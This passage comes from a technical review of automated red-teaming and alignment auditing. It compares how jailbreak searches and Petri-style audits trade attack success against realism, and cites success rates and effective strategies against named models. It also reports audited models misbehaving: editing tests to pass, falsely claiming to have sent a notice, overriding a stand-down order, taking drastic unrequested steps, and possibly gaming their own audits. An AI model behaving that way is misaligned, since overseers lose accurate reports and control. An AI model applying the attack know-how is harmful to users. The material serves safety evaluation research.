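The full version of CoFiBreak was about as successful as SEMA against the Llama model it trained on, and its attacks were about twice as diverse. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, it reached 98.8% of the goals within ten attempts, compared with 97.1% for SEMA. Against models it hadn't trained on, it reached 71.0% of the goals for Claude Opus 4.6, where the next best method reached 36.0%, but 20.0% for GPT-5-mini, where SEMA reached 26.9%.

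Song and colleagues also counted the different strategies used in successful attacks, based on a separate catalogue of 397. They compared equal numbers of successful attacks so that a method's higher success rate wouldn't inflate its count. CoFiBreak used 1.6 times as many strategies as SEMA against Claude Opus 4.6, 1.9 times as many against GPT-5-mini and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

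This matters for coverage because the models failed in different ways. Fictional framing was the most common successful strategy against GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were most common against the other two. The ten most common strategies made up only 47–55% of all uses, so an attacker that used only a few would have missed many less common ones.

These counts don't show what the gate contributed, because SEMA has no diversity reward and Song and colleagues didn't count strategies for CoFiBreak without the gate. The evidence for the gate's own effect comes from the small test with 30 goals.

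### Petri's threshold on realism

A tester can also put the threshold on realism and then look for the worst behaviour among the scenarios that pass. Petri 2.0, which Anthropic released in January 2026, does roughly this. A filter checks everything the auditor is about to send to the target, including user messages, tool results and the system prompt. If something looks too implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the target sees it.

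Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute's red team now develop Petri together, and their documentation describes the current version of the filter. According to Meridian Labs' *Approvals*, a model scores each action from 0 to 1, and by default an action needs at least 0.6 to go through. The model sees the conversation so far, the target's tools, the proposed action and the instructions for the scenario. It marks actions down for signs such as:

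- placeholder names like "John Doe"
- suspiciously round numbers
- documents without the clutter of real ones
- any mention of testing.

A rejected action comes back with advice on how to fix it. If the model fails to return a valid score, the action goes through.

The filter is off by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and testers can set their own cutoff. The auditor model grades its own actions unless testers choose another model to do so.

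Anthropic also rewrote many of the scenario instructions by hand. The old ones often left gaps that the auditor filled with implausible details, so the new ones give specific names, places and background. They drop statements that nobody is monitoring the target, and opportunities to misbehave now appear later and less obviously.

Anthropic tested both changes on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges, and measured how often a target said it seemed to be in a test. The table gives the median reduction for Claude models, relative to the original rate.

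| Change | Reduction in voiced suspicion |
|---|---|
| Rewritten scenarios only | 21.7% |
| Filter only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If the two changes worked independently, their combined reduction would be about 51%, so they overlap only a little. Anthropic expects unvoiced suspicion to have fallen too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

#### Which failures became rarer

For most targets, rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same. The main exception was what Anthropic calls unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody asked for. Its rate fell for several models, especially with both changes in place. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was probably because the planted temptations now appeared later and among routine material, so some targets missed or ignored them.

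That fall could mean that the old scenarios exaggerated the problem, because real evidence of wrongdoing rarely sits in plain view in the first file a model opens. It could also mean that the new scenarios no longer test for the problem, since a target that never notices the evidence hasn't shown how it would react. A tester can't tell which from the average rate, but could separate the transcripts in which the target noticed the evidence from those in which it didn't.

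Misbehaviour can rise or fall as tests become more realistic. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary of the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, notes that making Claude models less aware of being tested has led to more misbehaviour, while lower awareness in some other models has been associated with less misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a test of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage almost to zero.

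Making an audit more realistic sometimes has little effect on how the model behaves. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code to use in programming tasks with an impossible test. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated by changing the test about as often as before.

#### Why the filter leaves audits recognisable

The filter checks one action at a time, but a target sees the whole conversation. If an audit contains 30 actions and each independently has a 95% chance of not giving the test away, the whole audit goes undetected only 21% of the time. A cutoff that seems strict for a single action may therefore be lenient for an audit.

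When Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the filter on coding scenarios, it left the realism win rate against GPT-5.5 at no more than 1%. The same study introduces critique refinement, which revises every action for realism, including those that would have passed the filter.

### Cues that the scenario needs

Some signs of a test come from the task itself, such as the target having unusual authority, secret information or conflicting goals, and can't be removed without removing the test. Anthropic distinguishes these from cues in the environment, such as a user who behaves oddly or tools that contradict each other. The filter should remove only the environmental cues. Anthropic admits that the boundary is often unclear and that the filter sometimes gets it wrong.

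For example, a scenario needs some opportunity to misbehave, so a planted temptation is part of the task. But a temptation that is too convenient is one of the clearest signs that the environment is artificial. Making it subtler improves realism but weakens the test, which is probably what happened with unprompted initiative.

The distinction comes from Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which offers good evidence for it. They built a test environment that closely imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it to rerun ordinary tasks from their institute's work. Models struggled to tell these tests from the real sessions, and the best one identified the test 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But when the same environment contained an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could usually pick out the test, and they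 often gave the high stakes as their reason.

Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown. Adding real prompts and tools left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real prompts and tools raised it only to 19.3%.

A strict realism threshold would throw out most scenarios of this kind, including some that could really happen. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models the opening messages from real conversations in which users had made harmful requests. Each model said in about 1% of cases that it might be in a test. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion need not invalidate an evaluation as long as the tasks are as common in the test as in deployment, because the model would be suspicious in both. That is a reason for testers to apply the threshold to the environment and choose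 the tasks separately.

A realism threshold is also only as stable as the judge's ratings. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon found that judges rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in a pair. Having a judge choose between two transcripts also implied more realism than having it score them one at a time, by 4–7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28–45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

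Shifts much smaller than that can change the result. If Petri's default cutoff of 0.6 applied to the running example, only D and E would pass, and D, an ordinary request that draws a moderate fault, would win. If the judge gave every failure 0.10 more for realism, C would also pass, and it would win. If it gave every failure 0.15 less, only E would pass. The worst failure found could have a success score of 0.52, 0.30 or 0.10, depending on how lenient the judge is.

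### What falls just below the line

A threshold on success is most likely to exclude mild failures that happen in everyday use. At 0.5, the search loses D and E, which have the highest realism of the six. It can also lose severe failures that happen only occasionally. Suppose a request draws a disastrous reply one time in 20 and a harmless one otherwise. If the judge averages many replies, the request's success score will be about 0.05, far below any useful threshold. If the judge scores a single reply, the request will pass 5% of the time and look like a chance result.

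With a threshold on realism, the search loses severe failures that have strange triggers, such as A. A deliberate attacker might exploit these failures. The search also loses plausible failures in situations that the judge rates as suspicious, such as real requests for harmful help. Petri's filter reduces these losses because the auditor can rewrite a rejected action instead of abandoning it, so the search loses only the failures that no longer happen once the trigger looks ordinary.

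Judges' errors matter most for scores near the threshold, and the more requests a search tries, the more likely it is that one passes by mistake. Suppose the judge's success scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. D's true score is 0.30, so it has about a 2% chance of passing a threshold of 0.5. But a search that tried 100 similar requests would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes. D is more realistic than C, so the mistaken pass would rank first. Judging the winners a second time, with fresh replies from the target, would catch most of these errors.

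A success threshold hides differences in severity among the failures that pass it. A gate at 0.5 ranks the passing failures C, F, B, A. If the search keeps only the top three, it discards A, the most severe, and keeps F, a weaker version of C. Attack success rates hide the same differences, because a search whose attacks all score 0.51 and one whose attacks all score 0.98 would both have a 100% success rate.

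Testers can record the raw scores and sort the passing attacks by severity afterwards, but this can't recover failures that the search missed because they earned no extra reward. Keeping some reward for success above the gate, as CoFiBreak does, directs the search toward these failures, but testers then have to choose weights again. Testers can also run the search at several thresholds. In the running example, gates on success at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would select E, D, C, B and A, respectively.

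## What happens when one objective has strict priority?

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, any difference in the first score outweighs every difference in the second. Alphabetical order works the same way, because the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

The second score therefore rarely matters when a judge grades finely, as in the running example, where the near-gibberish breach (A) wins outright. If success scores had two decimal places and were evenly spread from 0 to 1, two random candidates would tie about 1% of the time.

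The small differences that decide the winner may also be noise. If the judge's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, two equally successful attacks will typically get ratings about 0.1 apart.

### Treating near-ties as ties

A tolerance band fixes this by treating candidates as equal if their first scores are close enough. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple procedure in which the search finds the best first score, keeps every candidate within a set tolerance of it, and then chooses among those on the second score.

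In the running example, A has the best success score, 0.98. With a tolerance of 0.3, A and the contrived role-play (B) both qualify, and B wins because it is more realistic. The plausible request (C) wins at a tolerance of 0.5, D at 0.7 and E at 0.9.

Measuring the tolerance from the best score prevents cycles in the ranking. Suppose the search instead compared attacks in pairs and treated success scores within 0.1 of each other as equal. Three attacks with success scores of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74 and realism scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would form a cycle. The second beats the first on realism, the third beats the second on realism, and the first beats the third on success.

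Measuring from the best score also has a drawback, because the band moves when the search finds a new best. Before the search finds A, the best success score is B's 0.70, and a tolerance of 0.2 selects C. Once it finds A, the band starts at 0.78 and only A qualifies, so one extreme breach can exclude every plausible failure.

A fixed threshold doesn't move in this way. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a traveller who might want to arrive within 30 minutes, or to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. In the fixed version, the search treats all scores above the threshold as equal but still ranks the scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5 on success, the order is C, F, B, A, D, E. Unlike a plain threshold rule, this ranks D above E although both fail, so the search can favour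 more successful attacks even before any attack passes.

An attacker that accepts a slightly weaker move at every turn could end up with a much weaker attack, because the tolerances can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once training has settled, the total loss on the first objective is at most the tolerance divided by one minus the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 100 times the tolerance.

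### Failure first, then likelihood

Strict priority works more naturally when the first score is yes or no, because ties are then common. In adaptive stress testing, for example, any simulated run that ends in failure ranks above every run that doesn't, and likelier failures rank above less likely ones.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two planes pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The attacker controlled the random events in the simulation, and the team reported its findings to the system's developers.

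Lee and colleagues wanted likely failures because a search can almost always find some failure. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, for example, and no driving software could prevent the crash. Their aim was to find the run that maximises

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ), provided that the run ends in failure.

Each x is what happens in the environment at one time step, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement, and p(x) is its probability given the situation at that moment. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so the method gives the attacker a reward of log p(x) at each step. As with the product rule, adding logarithms ranks runs in the same order as multiplying their probabilities, so the run with the highest total is also the most probable. Realism here means likelihood under a model of the environment, so no judge has to rate it.

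A large penalty for runs that end without a failure gives finding a failure priority over the other objectives. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) sets this penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. Because the penalty is smaller when the car ends closer to a pedestrian, the attacker can improve before it has caused any collisions.

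Suppose the attacker has found two collisions, each three steps long. The table compares these invented runs with a third in which the car stops two metres from the pedestrian.

| Run | Probability of each step | Probability of the run | Sum of logs | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out and the car brakes too late | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | −4.83 | 0 | −4.83 |
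| Pedestrian swerves into the side of the car | 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.0005 | −7.60 | 0 | −7.60 |
| No collision | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 | 12,000 | −12,000.32 |

Both collisions score far above the safe run, and the late braking ranks first because it is 16 times as likely as the swerve. The reward is a weighted sum, so it gives failure strict priority only when the penalty exceeds any possible difference in log-likelihood. If the penalty were only 5, the safe run would score −5.32 and rank above the swerve.

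Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likeliest failure also sets a limit, since every other failure is at most as likely. That limit holds for single runs, and only if the search has really found the likeliest one. It doesn't hold for types of failure. If the pedestrian could swerve into the car in 100 different ways, each with a probability of 0.0005, swerves would cause a collision 5% of the time. They would then be about six times as common as the late braking that the search ranks first. (Sampling failures in proportion to their probability avoids this problem.)

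Lee and colleagues' method also doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure, so a light collision at walking pace counts as much as a fatal crash. The search will under-sample severe failures if they are even slightly less likely than mild ones.

#### When the likelihood is only approximate

Any error in the environment model carries over into the estimate of how realistic a failure is. For example, the crosswalk model in the 2019 study by Koren and colleagues assumes that pedestrians on average keep walking in a straight line at a steady speed, but the researchers say real behaviour could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

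The study also replaced the log-probability with a simpler measure based on M, each action's distance from the expected action in approximate standard deviations. Under the model's bell-shaped distribution, the log-probability falls with the square of M. The reward instead subtracts log(1 + M), which grows much more slowly, so the reward penalizes extreme actions too little.

For example, a run with four actions at a distance of 1 is about 400 times as likely as a run with one action at a distance of 4, if every other action is exactly as expected. But the simpler measure gives the likelier run −2.77 and the other −1.61, so the attacker would prefer one violent swerve to four small, ordinary deviations.

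### Unavoidable and repeated failures

The crosswalk study tested three starting positions, and in two of them the pedestrian was to blame for the collision the search found. Only the third revealed a problem the developers could fix. The driving software ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, which left it little time to react. Koren and colleagues concluded that testers should count only collisions that were the car's fault.

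In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) identified two general biases in adaptive stress testing. The method tended to find failures that the car could not have avoided, and it kept returning failures of the same type.

Both follow from the reward. A competent car avoids most avoidable collisions, so those that remain may require an unlikely combination of movement and sensor error. A pedestrian can walk into a stationary car without any such error. The reward also doesn't depend on earlier failures, so once the attacker has found a likely type of failure, it gets no extra reward for finding a different one.

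Corso and colleagues tried a separate change to the reward for each problem.

#### Counting only failures that are the car's fault

They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, to exclude unavoidable failures. The rules specify, for instance, how hard a car must brake once the distance to an obstacle becomes unsafe. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules in more than a set fraction of the time steps.

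The researchers trained one attacker with each reward and sampled 1,000 runs from each attacker. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every collision, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to fail to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

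The new reward also replaced the distance term with the fraction of time steps in which the car broke the rules. The published formula subtracts this fraction, which would discourage rule-breaking before the attacker finds a qualifying collision, but the explanation implies that the reward should encourage it. This may be a misprint.

Lee and colleagues offer another way to filter out unavoidable failures. Their differential version runs a new system alongside an older one and looks for failures that happen only to the new one. A collision that no system could avoid would happen to both, so it wouldn't count. But the comparison also misses avoidable failures that the two systems share.

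#### Rewarding failures that differ from earlier ones

To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues gave each failure a bonus for its average distance from the best failures already found. They measured that distance by dividing each path into the same number of segments and comparing the segments' centres. In the test, two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. Each search returned 25 failures after the same number of iterations.

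| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward with the diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Cars get too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

In the original search, the front car typically stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then approached it. With the diversity bonus, the search found two weaknesses in the driving software that the original search had missed. But the pedestrian caused 60% of the failures found with the bonus, because the bonus doesn't exclude such failures. The researchers left combining the two changes to future work.

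With the novelty bonus, failures still have strict priority over safe runs, but the attacker now ranks failures against each other by a weighted sum of likelihood and novelty, not by likelihood alone. A sufficiently unusual failure can therefore outrank a more likely one.

### Why the method changes on language models

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) modifies adaptive stress testing for language models. It searches for attacks that are likely to occur in ordinary text, using the target model itself to measure likelihood. But its safety classifier rates each reply on a continuous scale, so there is no sharp line between failure and success. The reward is a weighted sum of two unsafety scores and the attack's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Failure therefore no longer has strict priority, and a likely attack that draws a safe reply can score higher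 than an unlikely one that works.

The main target was the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, which continues text and hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The classifier rated 39.0% of its replies to these attacks as unsafe, compared with 7.4% with the best of the other methods. The attacks were only slightly less likely than text from an untrained attacker. Reducing the weight on likelihood raised the success rate but made the attacks less likely, as it would in any search where the two objectives conflict.

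Likelihood is also a weaker measure of realism here than in a traffic simulation. It measures how likely the target is to write a prompt, which may differ from how likely its users are to write it. One set of prompts that people had written to provoke chatbots scored as less likely than the trained attacker's prompts. Averaging the score over tokens stops the reward from penalising long attacks, but the score is then no longer the probability of the whole attack.

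### Realism first

A search can also give realism priority. Ahlqvist and colleagues do this in critique refinement, the method that revises each of a Petri auditor's actions before the target sees it. For every action:

1. The auditor writes a candidate, such as a user message or the result of a tool call.
2. A separate copy of the target criticises it and suggests how to make the conversation look more like real use.
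3. The auditor writes a revised version.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more real.

In the main experiments, the auditor started with four candidate actions, revised each twice, and chose between them in a knockout tournament. The most realistic candidate always wins, whereas Petri's realism filter accepts any action that passes a cutoff. The auditor still has instructions about what to test, but a candidate gets no credit in the tournament for how much misbehaviour it might reveal.

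The table shows realism win rates, which would ideally be about 50%. The last column gives the change in a judge's overall rating of how concerning the target's behaviour was.

| Target | Ordinary audits | Critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

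The targets also voiced less suspicion of being in a test, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so in the first place.

Most of the gain in realism seems to come from the revisions. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 more candidates to choose from, the win rate barely changed. With 16 rounds of revision and no extra candidates, it rose from 9% to 34%. A ranking rule can pick only from the actions the attacker proposes, so it doesn't help much when all of them are unrealistic.

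#### Which failures this search finds

The realistic audits were subtler, longer and slower to reach the point. The next table shows how many audits the judge scored at least 5 out of 10 for each type of misbehaviour. Each target had almost 150 scenarios.

| Type of misbehaviour | Target | Ordinary audits | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going along with something the audit made look legitimate | Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 19 |
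| | Opus 4.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreporting or breaking procedure in long tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 17 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 5 | 14 |
| Taking drastic steps nobody requested | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 5 |

In one audit, a senior lawyer dismissed Sonnet 4.6's objection, and the model then drafted legal entries on grounds it had called unsound in its own memo. In another, Opus 4.8 told a director that it had sent a notice to two people, but it had no email tool and had only written a file.

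The extra misreporting may be due more to the audits' length than to their realism. The share of Opus 4.8 audits that reached the limit of 30 auditor turns rose from 6% to 46%, and a longer task gives the target more chances to claim to have done something it hasn't.

The fall in GPT-5.5's drastic actions doesn't show that the model is unlikely to take them. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the ordinary audit, it found falsified reports, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. The realistic version had no falsified report in progress and no order to stand down, and GPT-5.5 raised a single alert through the approved route. When Sonnet 4.6 was the target, the realistic version did build up to a crisis, and Sonnet 4.6 notified the regulator. Feedback from each target had shaped that target's audit, so GPT-5.5 never faced the crisis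 that Sonnet 4.6 did.

Giving realism priority can also pull an audit away from what it is supposed to test. A judge's average rating of how closely GPT-5.5's audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Some of these audits consisted of routine work until they ran out of turns. The cause was GPT-5.5's feedback, which mentioned the test's specific goal in about 9% of critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 gave the feedback instead, the audits followed their instructions more closely again.

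Giving realism strict priority in the running example selects the everyday request with a slight fault (E). *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that giving the auditor a tool that wrote more realistic prompts made the simulated users more believable but didn't make whole audits more realistic. The story's structure and the harmful scenario itself still revealed that the audits were tests. A search that puts realism first is therefore rewarded for making the scenario less harmful.

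### The same budget spent on more attempts

Critique refinement takes a lot of compute, so Ahlqvist and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that uses a similar amount. They gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it return to earlier points to try other approaches. The median number of branches per audit was eight for Sonnet 4.6, nine for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. Keeping the most concerning branch amounts to giving success strict priority.

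For all three targets, that branch was more concerning than the audit from critique refinement, but much less realistic. Choosing the most realistic branch instead didn't close the gap, as these realism win rates from 50 scenarios show:

| Method | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit | 8.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Most realistic branch | 17.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Critique refinement | 27.8% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

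The comparison of concerning behaviour is less clear than it looks because later branches often strayed from the test. The average rating for following instructions fell from at least 0.85 on the first branch to about 0.5 or lower from the fourth onwards. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, among branches that stayed close to the instructions, the most concerning one for Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36, almost the same as critique refinement (0.35) and higher than an ordinary audit (0.23).

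Picking the highest of several noisy ratings also exaggerates the result. If eight branches were equally concerning and the judge's ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest rating would be about 0.07 too high on average. The researchers avoided this problem for realism by choosing the branch with one set of comparisons and scoring it with another. Otherwise, the measured win rate of the most realistic Sonnet 4.6 branch would have been 25.8% instead of 17.6%. But they used the same ratings to choose and score the most concerning branch, so its lead is probably somewhat too large.

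### Which objective should come first?

Ahlqvist and colleagues advise testers who want to find as much misbehaviour as possible to spend the budget on more branches, since current models rarely seem to game evaluations. They recommend critique refinement for testers who worry that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

The first part of this advice holds up for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but is doubtful for Sonnet 4.6, where the advantage nearly vanished among audits that stayed on topic. The advice also treats misbehaviour as a single quantity. A developer who already knows that a model takes drastic steps under pressure may learn more from one case of misreporting than from a worse example of the same behaviour.

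The evidence for the second part is weaker. If realistic audits reveal behaviour that a model hides in obvious tests, making audits more realistic should change the results by reducing the model's suspicion. But GPT-5.5 voiced almost no suspicion even in ordinary audits, and its behaviour still changed in more realistic ones, apparently because the situations had changed. In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, a much larger gain in realism didn't significantly change how often the target cheated. Critique refinement also leaves many opportunities for gaming, since Opus 4.8 could still identify the audit in 93% of comparisons.

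Critique refinement poses a further risk if the target is trying to game the test, because it lets copies of the target influence its own audit. The copies could steer the auditor towards harmless scenarios or leave signs that the conversation is a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no evidence of this. A tester could reduce the risk by using a different model for the feedback and the comparisons.

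Which objective to put first depends on what the tester wants to know. Putting success first suits a tester who wants to know whether a failure is possible at all, such as a developer defending against deliberate attackers. If the tester wants to know how the target behaves in ordinary work, realism is the better first priority, as long as the audits still contain the situation under test.

A tolerance band could help with that last condition. Pairwise comparison always picks one candidate without showing how close the others were, but Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested a version in which the target estimates the probability that a conversation is real. With four rounds of revision on Sonnet 4.6, this version had a realism win rate of 37%, versus 30% for pairwise comparison. A tester could keep every candidate whose estimated probability is within, say, 0.1 of the highest, then choose the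 one that follows the test's instructions most closely.

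## What does keeping the whole trade-off curve find?

With a weighted sum, a product, a threshold or strict priority, the tester must decide before the search how the scores should count. A search that uses Pareto comparison instead returns a range of failures, from the most successful to the most realistic, and the tester chooses among them afterwards.

Pareto comparison doesn't rank the failures on the Pareto front against each other, so a search that can keep only some of them needs another way to choose.

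### How NSGA-II builds a front

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced NSGA-II, which many later studies use. Each generation starts with a population of N candidates, and the algorithm then does the following:

1. It recombines and mutates some of the candidates to make N new ones.
2. It merges the old and new candidates, so that a good early find can't lose its place to a worse newcomer.
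3. It sorts all 2N into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front of the merged group, made up of the candidates that no other candidate dominates (beats under Pareto comparison). The algorithm sets these aside, finds the front of the rest, and repeats.
4. It fills the next population one layer at a time until a layer doesn't fit.
5. From that layer, it takes the candidates with the most empty space around them.

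The crowding distance measures the empty space around a candidate. For each score, the algorithm divides the gap between the candidate's two neighbours in the layer by the layer's range of that score, then adds the results. Candidates at either end of the layer get an infinite distance, so the algorithm keeps them.

In the running example, A to E form the first layer and F the second. The contrived role-play (B) has neighbours A and C, so its crowding distance is (0.98 − 0.52)/0.88 + (0.52 − 0.10)/0.88 = 1.00. D also gets 1.00, and the plausible request (C) gets 0.93. With room for five failures, the algorithm drops F. With room for four, it also drops C because C's neighbours are slightly closer together, even though C ranks first by product.

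Crowding distance also affects which candidates become parents. NSGA-II draws two at random and picks the one in the better layer, or the less crowded one if they share a layer. In a population made up of A to E, the two extreme failures would win 70% of these contests and C would win none. The effect is smaller in large populations. If all candidates are on the front, the two extremes win about 38% of contests in a population of 10 but only 4% in a population of 100.

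Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, checked how well NSGA-II recovers a known front. They corrupted the inputs of image, text and code models in four ways at once, such as blur for images and typing errors for text, with six levels of each. They scored each of the 1,296 combinations on how much it hurt the model's performance and how closely the inputs still resembled the originals. Testing every combination gave them the true front.

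NSGA-II recovered these fronts up to 2.15 times faster than other search methods, including one that used a single combined score. But it had to test between 36% and 89% of all the combinations, and the researchers had tuned its settings on the same benchmarks. The space of possible prompts is far too large to check this way, so a tester searching for attacks can't know how much of the true front is missing.

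### A front made of weighted sums

In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) built a front with a different method, evolutionary prompt optimization. They wanted prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a language model but still read like ordinary text. They suggest the method could also find attacks, though they weren't looking for any.

The population has eight slots, and each slot looks for the prompt that maximises

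activation − λ × average surprise

Surprise is how unlikely each token is under a language model. Each slot has its own λ, from 0.1 to 10. In every round, the algorithm makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed. It then pools the variants and fills each slot with the one that scores highest under that slot's λ.

In one test, the researchers looked for prompts that didn't contain the word "dog" but would make the model predict it as the next token. The table shows the trade-off curve they found. The lead is the model's raw score for "dog" minus its raw score for the most likely alternative, and perplexity measures surprise on an exponential scale. The last column is calculated from the other two.

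| Lead of "dog" | Perplexity | Lead gained per extra unit of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | – |
| 0.97 | 91 | 10.9 |
| 1.13 | 94 | 5.1 |
| 3.24 | 208 | 2.7 |
| 3.59 | 341 | 0.7 |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | 0.3 |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | 0.05 |

The researchers treat a perplexity of up to about 400 as normal for text this short. The last two prompts are far above that and contain stray symbols and word fragments. The final step nearly triples the perplexity for almost no gain.

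The gain in the last column falls at every step, so the points form an outward-bulging curve, as they do in all nine of the paper's fronts. The method produces this shape because each slot uses a weighted sum, which can pick only points on the convex hull. If the eight slots searched the running example for success plus λ times realism, four would hold A, four would hold E, and none would hold B, C or D. The curve is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the real front, as were the weighted sums that Zhao and colleagues ran.

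A front with many points can also contain little variety. For one neuron, the published front has 12 prompts, but eight are near-copies of a line about a "hit on TV". Results also vary between runs. In 60 runs from different random starts on another neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, argue that the method converges on minor variations of one prompt because all the prompts compete in a single pool. Their own method, which keeps prompts in separate groups that don't compete with each other, reached higher activation on 78.6% of 486 features of a small Gemma model. Even a simpler method that ran six independent searches with no fluency goal did so on 63.2%. Both comparisons measure only activation, which puts a method that also optimizes for fluency at a disadvantage.

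Fluency may not have helped much for this purpose, though. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to the simpler method, activation fell and human raters found the prompts no easier to interpret. Fluency matters more when testers want attacks that ordinary users might type.

### What the second score measured

Three studies describe their attacks on language models in terms of Pareto trade-offs, but only Jailbreak-Zero scores how realistic the prompts are.

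#### BlackDAN

*BlackDAN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses NSGA-II to evolve jailbreak prompts with two scores. The first is the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the target's reply is unsafe. The second is how similar in meaning the reply is to the harmful question, which discourages off-topic replies. The paper lists stealth among its aims, but neither score evaluates the prompt itself.

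The table compares BlackDAN with three earlier methods on 520 harmful requests. "No refusal" is the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase, and "harmful" is the share that a GPT-4 judge rated at least 5 out of 10.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, no refusal | Llama 2 7B, harmful | GPT-4, no refusal | GPT-4, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackDAN | 95.4% | 93.8% | 71.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepInception | 77.5% | 31.2% | 61.9% | 22.7% |
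| TAP | 30.2% | 23.5% | 36.0% | 11.9% |
| PAIR | 5.2% | 4.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% |

BlackDAN did far better than the three earlier methods against Llama 2. Against GPT-4, the judge rated most of the replies that avoided a refusal phrase as not harmful, and PAIR did slightly better on the judge's measure. The paper still describes BlackDAN as best on both measures for every model. None of the earlier methods uses a weighted sum of BlackDAN's two scores, so the comparison can't show whether keeping the whole trade-off curve helped.

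#### EvoJail

*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves attacks that scramble a harmful request and include instructions for unscrambling it. Its system, EvoJail, scores attack success and perplexity, with lower perplexity counting as better. The formula calculates perplexity on the target's reply, and nothing in the search penalises prompts that people can't understand, which the evolved prompts often are.

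The researchers score replies for fluency, reasoning that a fluent reply shows the target understood the scrambled request. But an attack that never works can also score well, because a polite refusal is fluent.

The comparison with six earlier methods used hypervolume, which for two scores is the area of the plot that a method's results match or beat. EvoJail had the largest area in 15 of 18 tests: all 12 on Llama models and three of the six on GPT-4.1 Nano. On new requests, it had the largest area in all four tests on Llama models and in neither of the two on GPT-4.1 Nano. Adding results to a set can never shrink this area, so methods that return many different attacks have an advantage.

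EvoJail also gives success more weight than a plain Pareto search would, because it chooses parents by success alone half the time and ranks the final front by success.

#### Jailbreak-Zero

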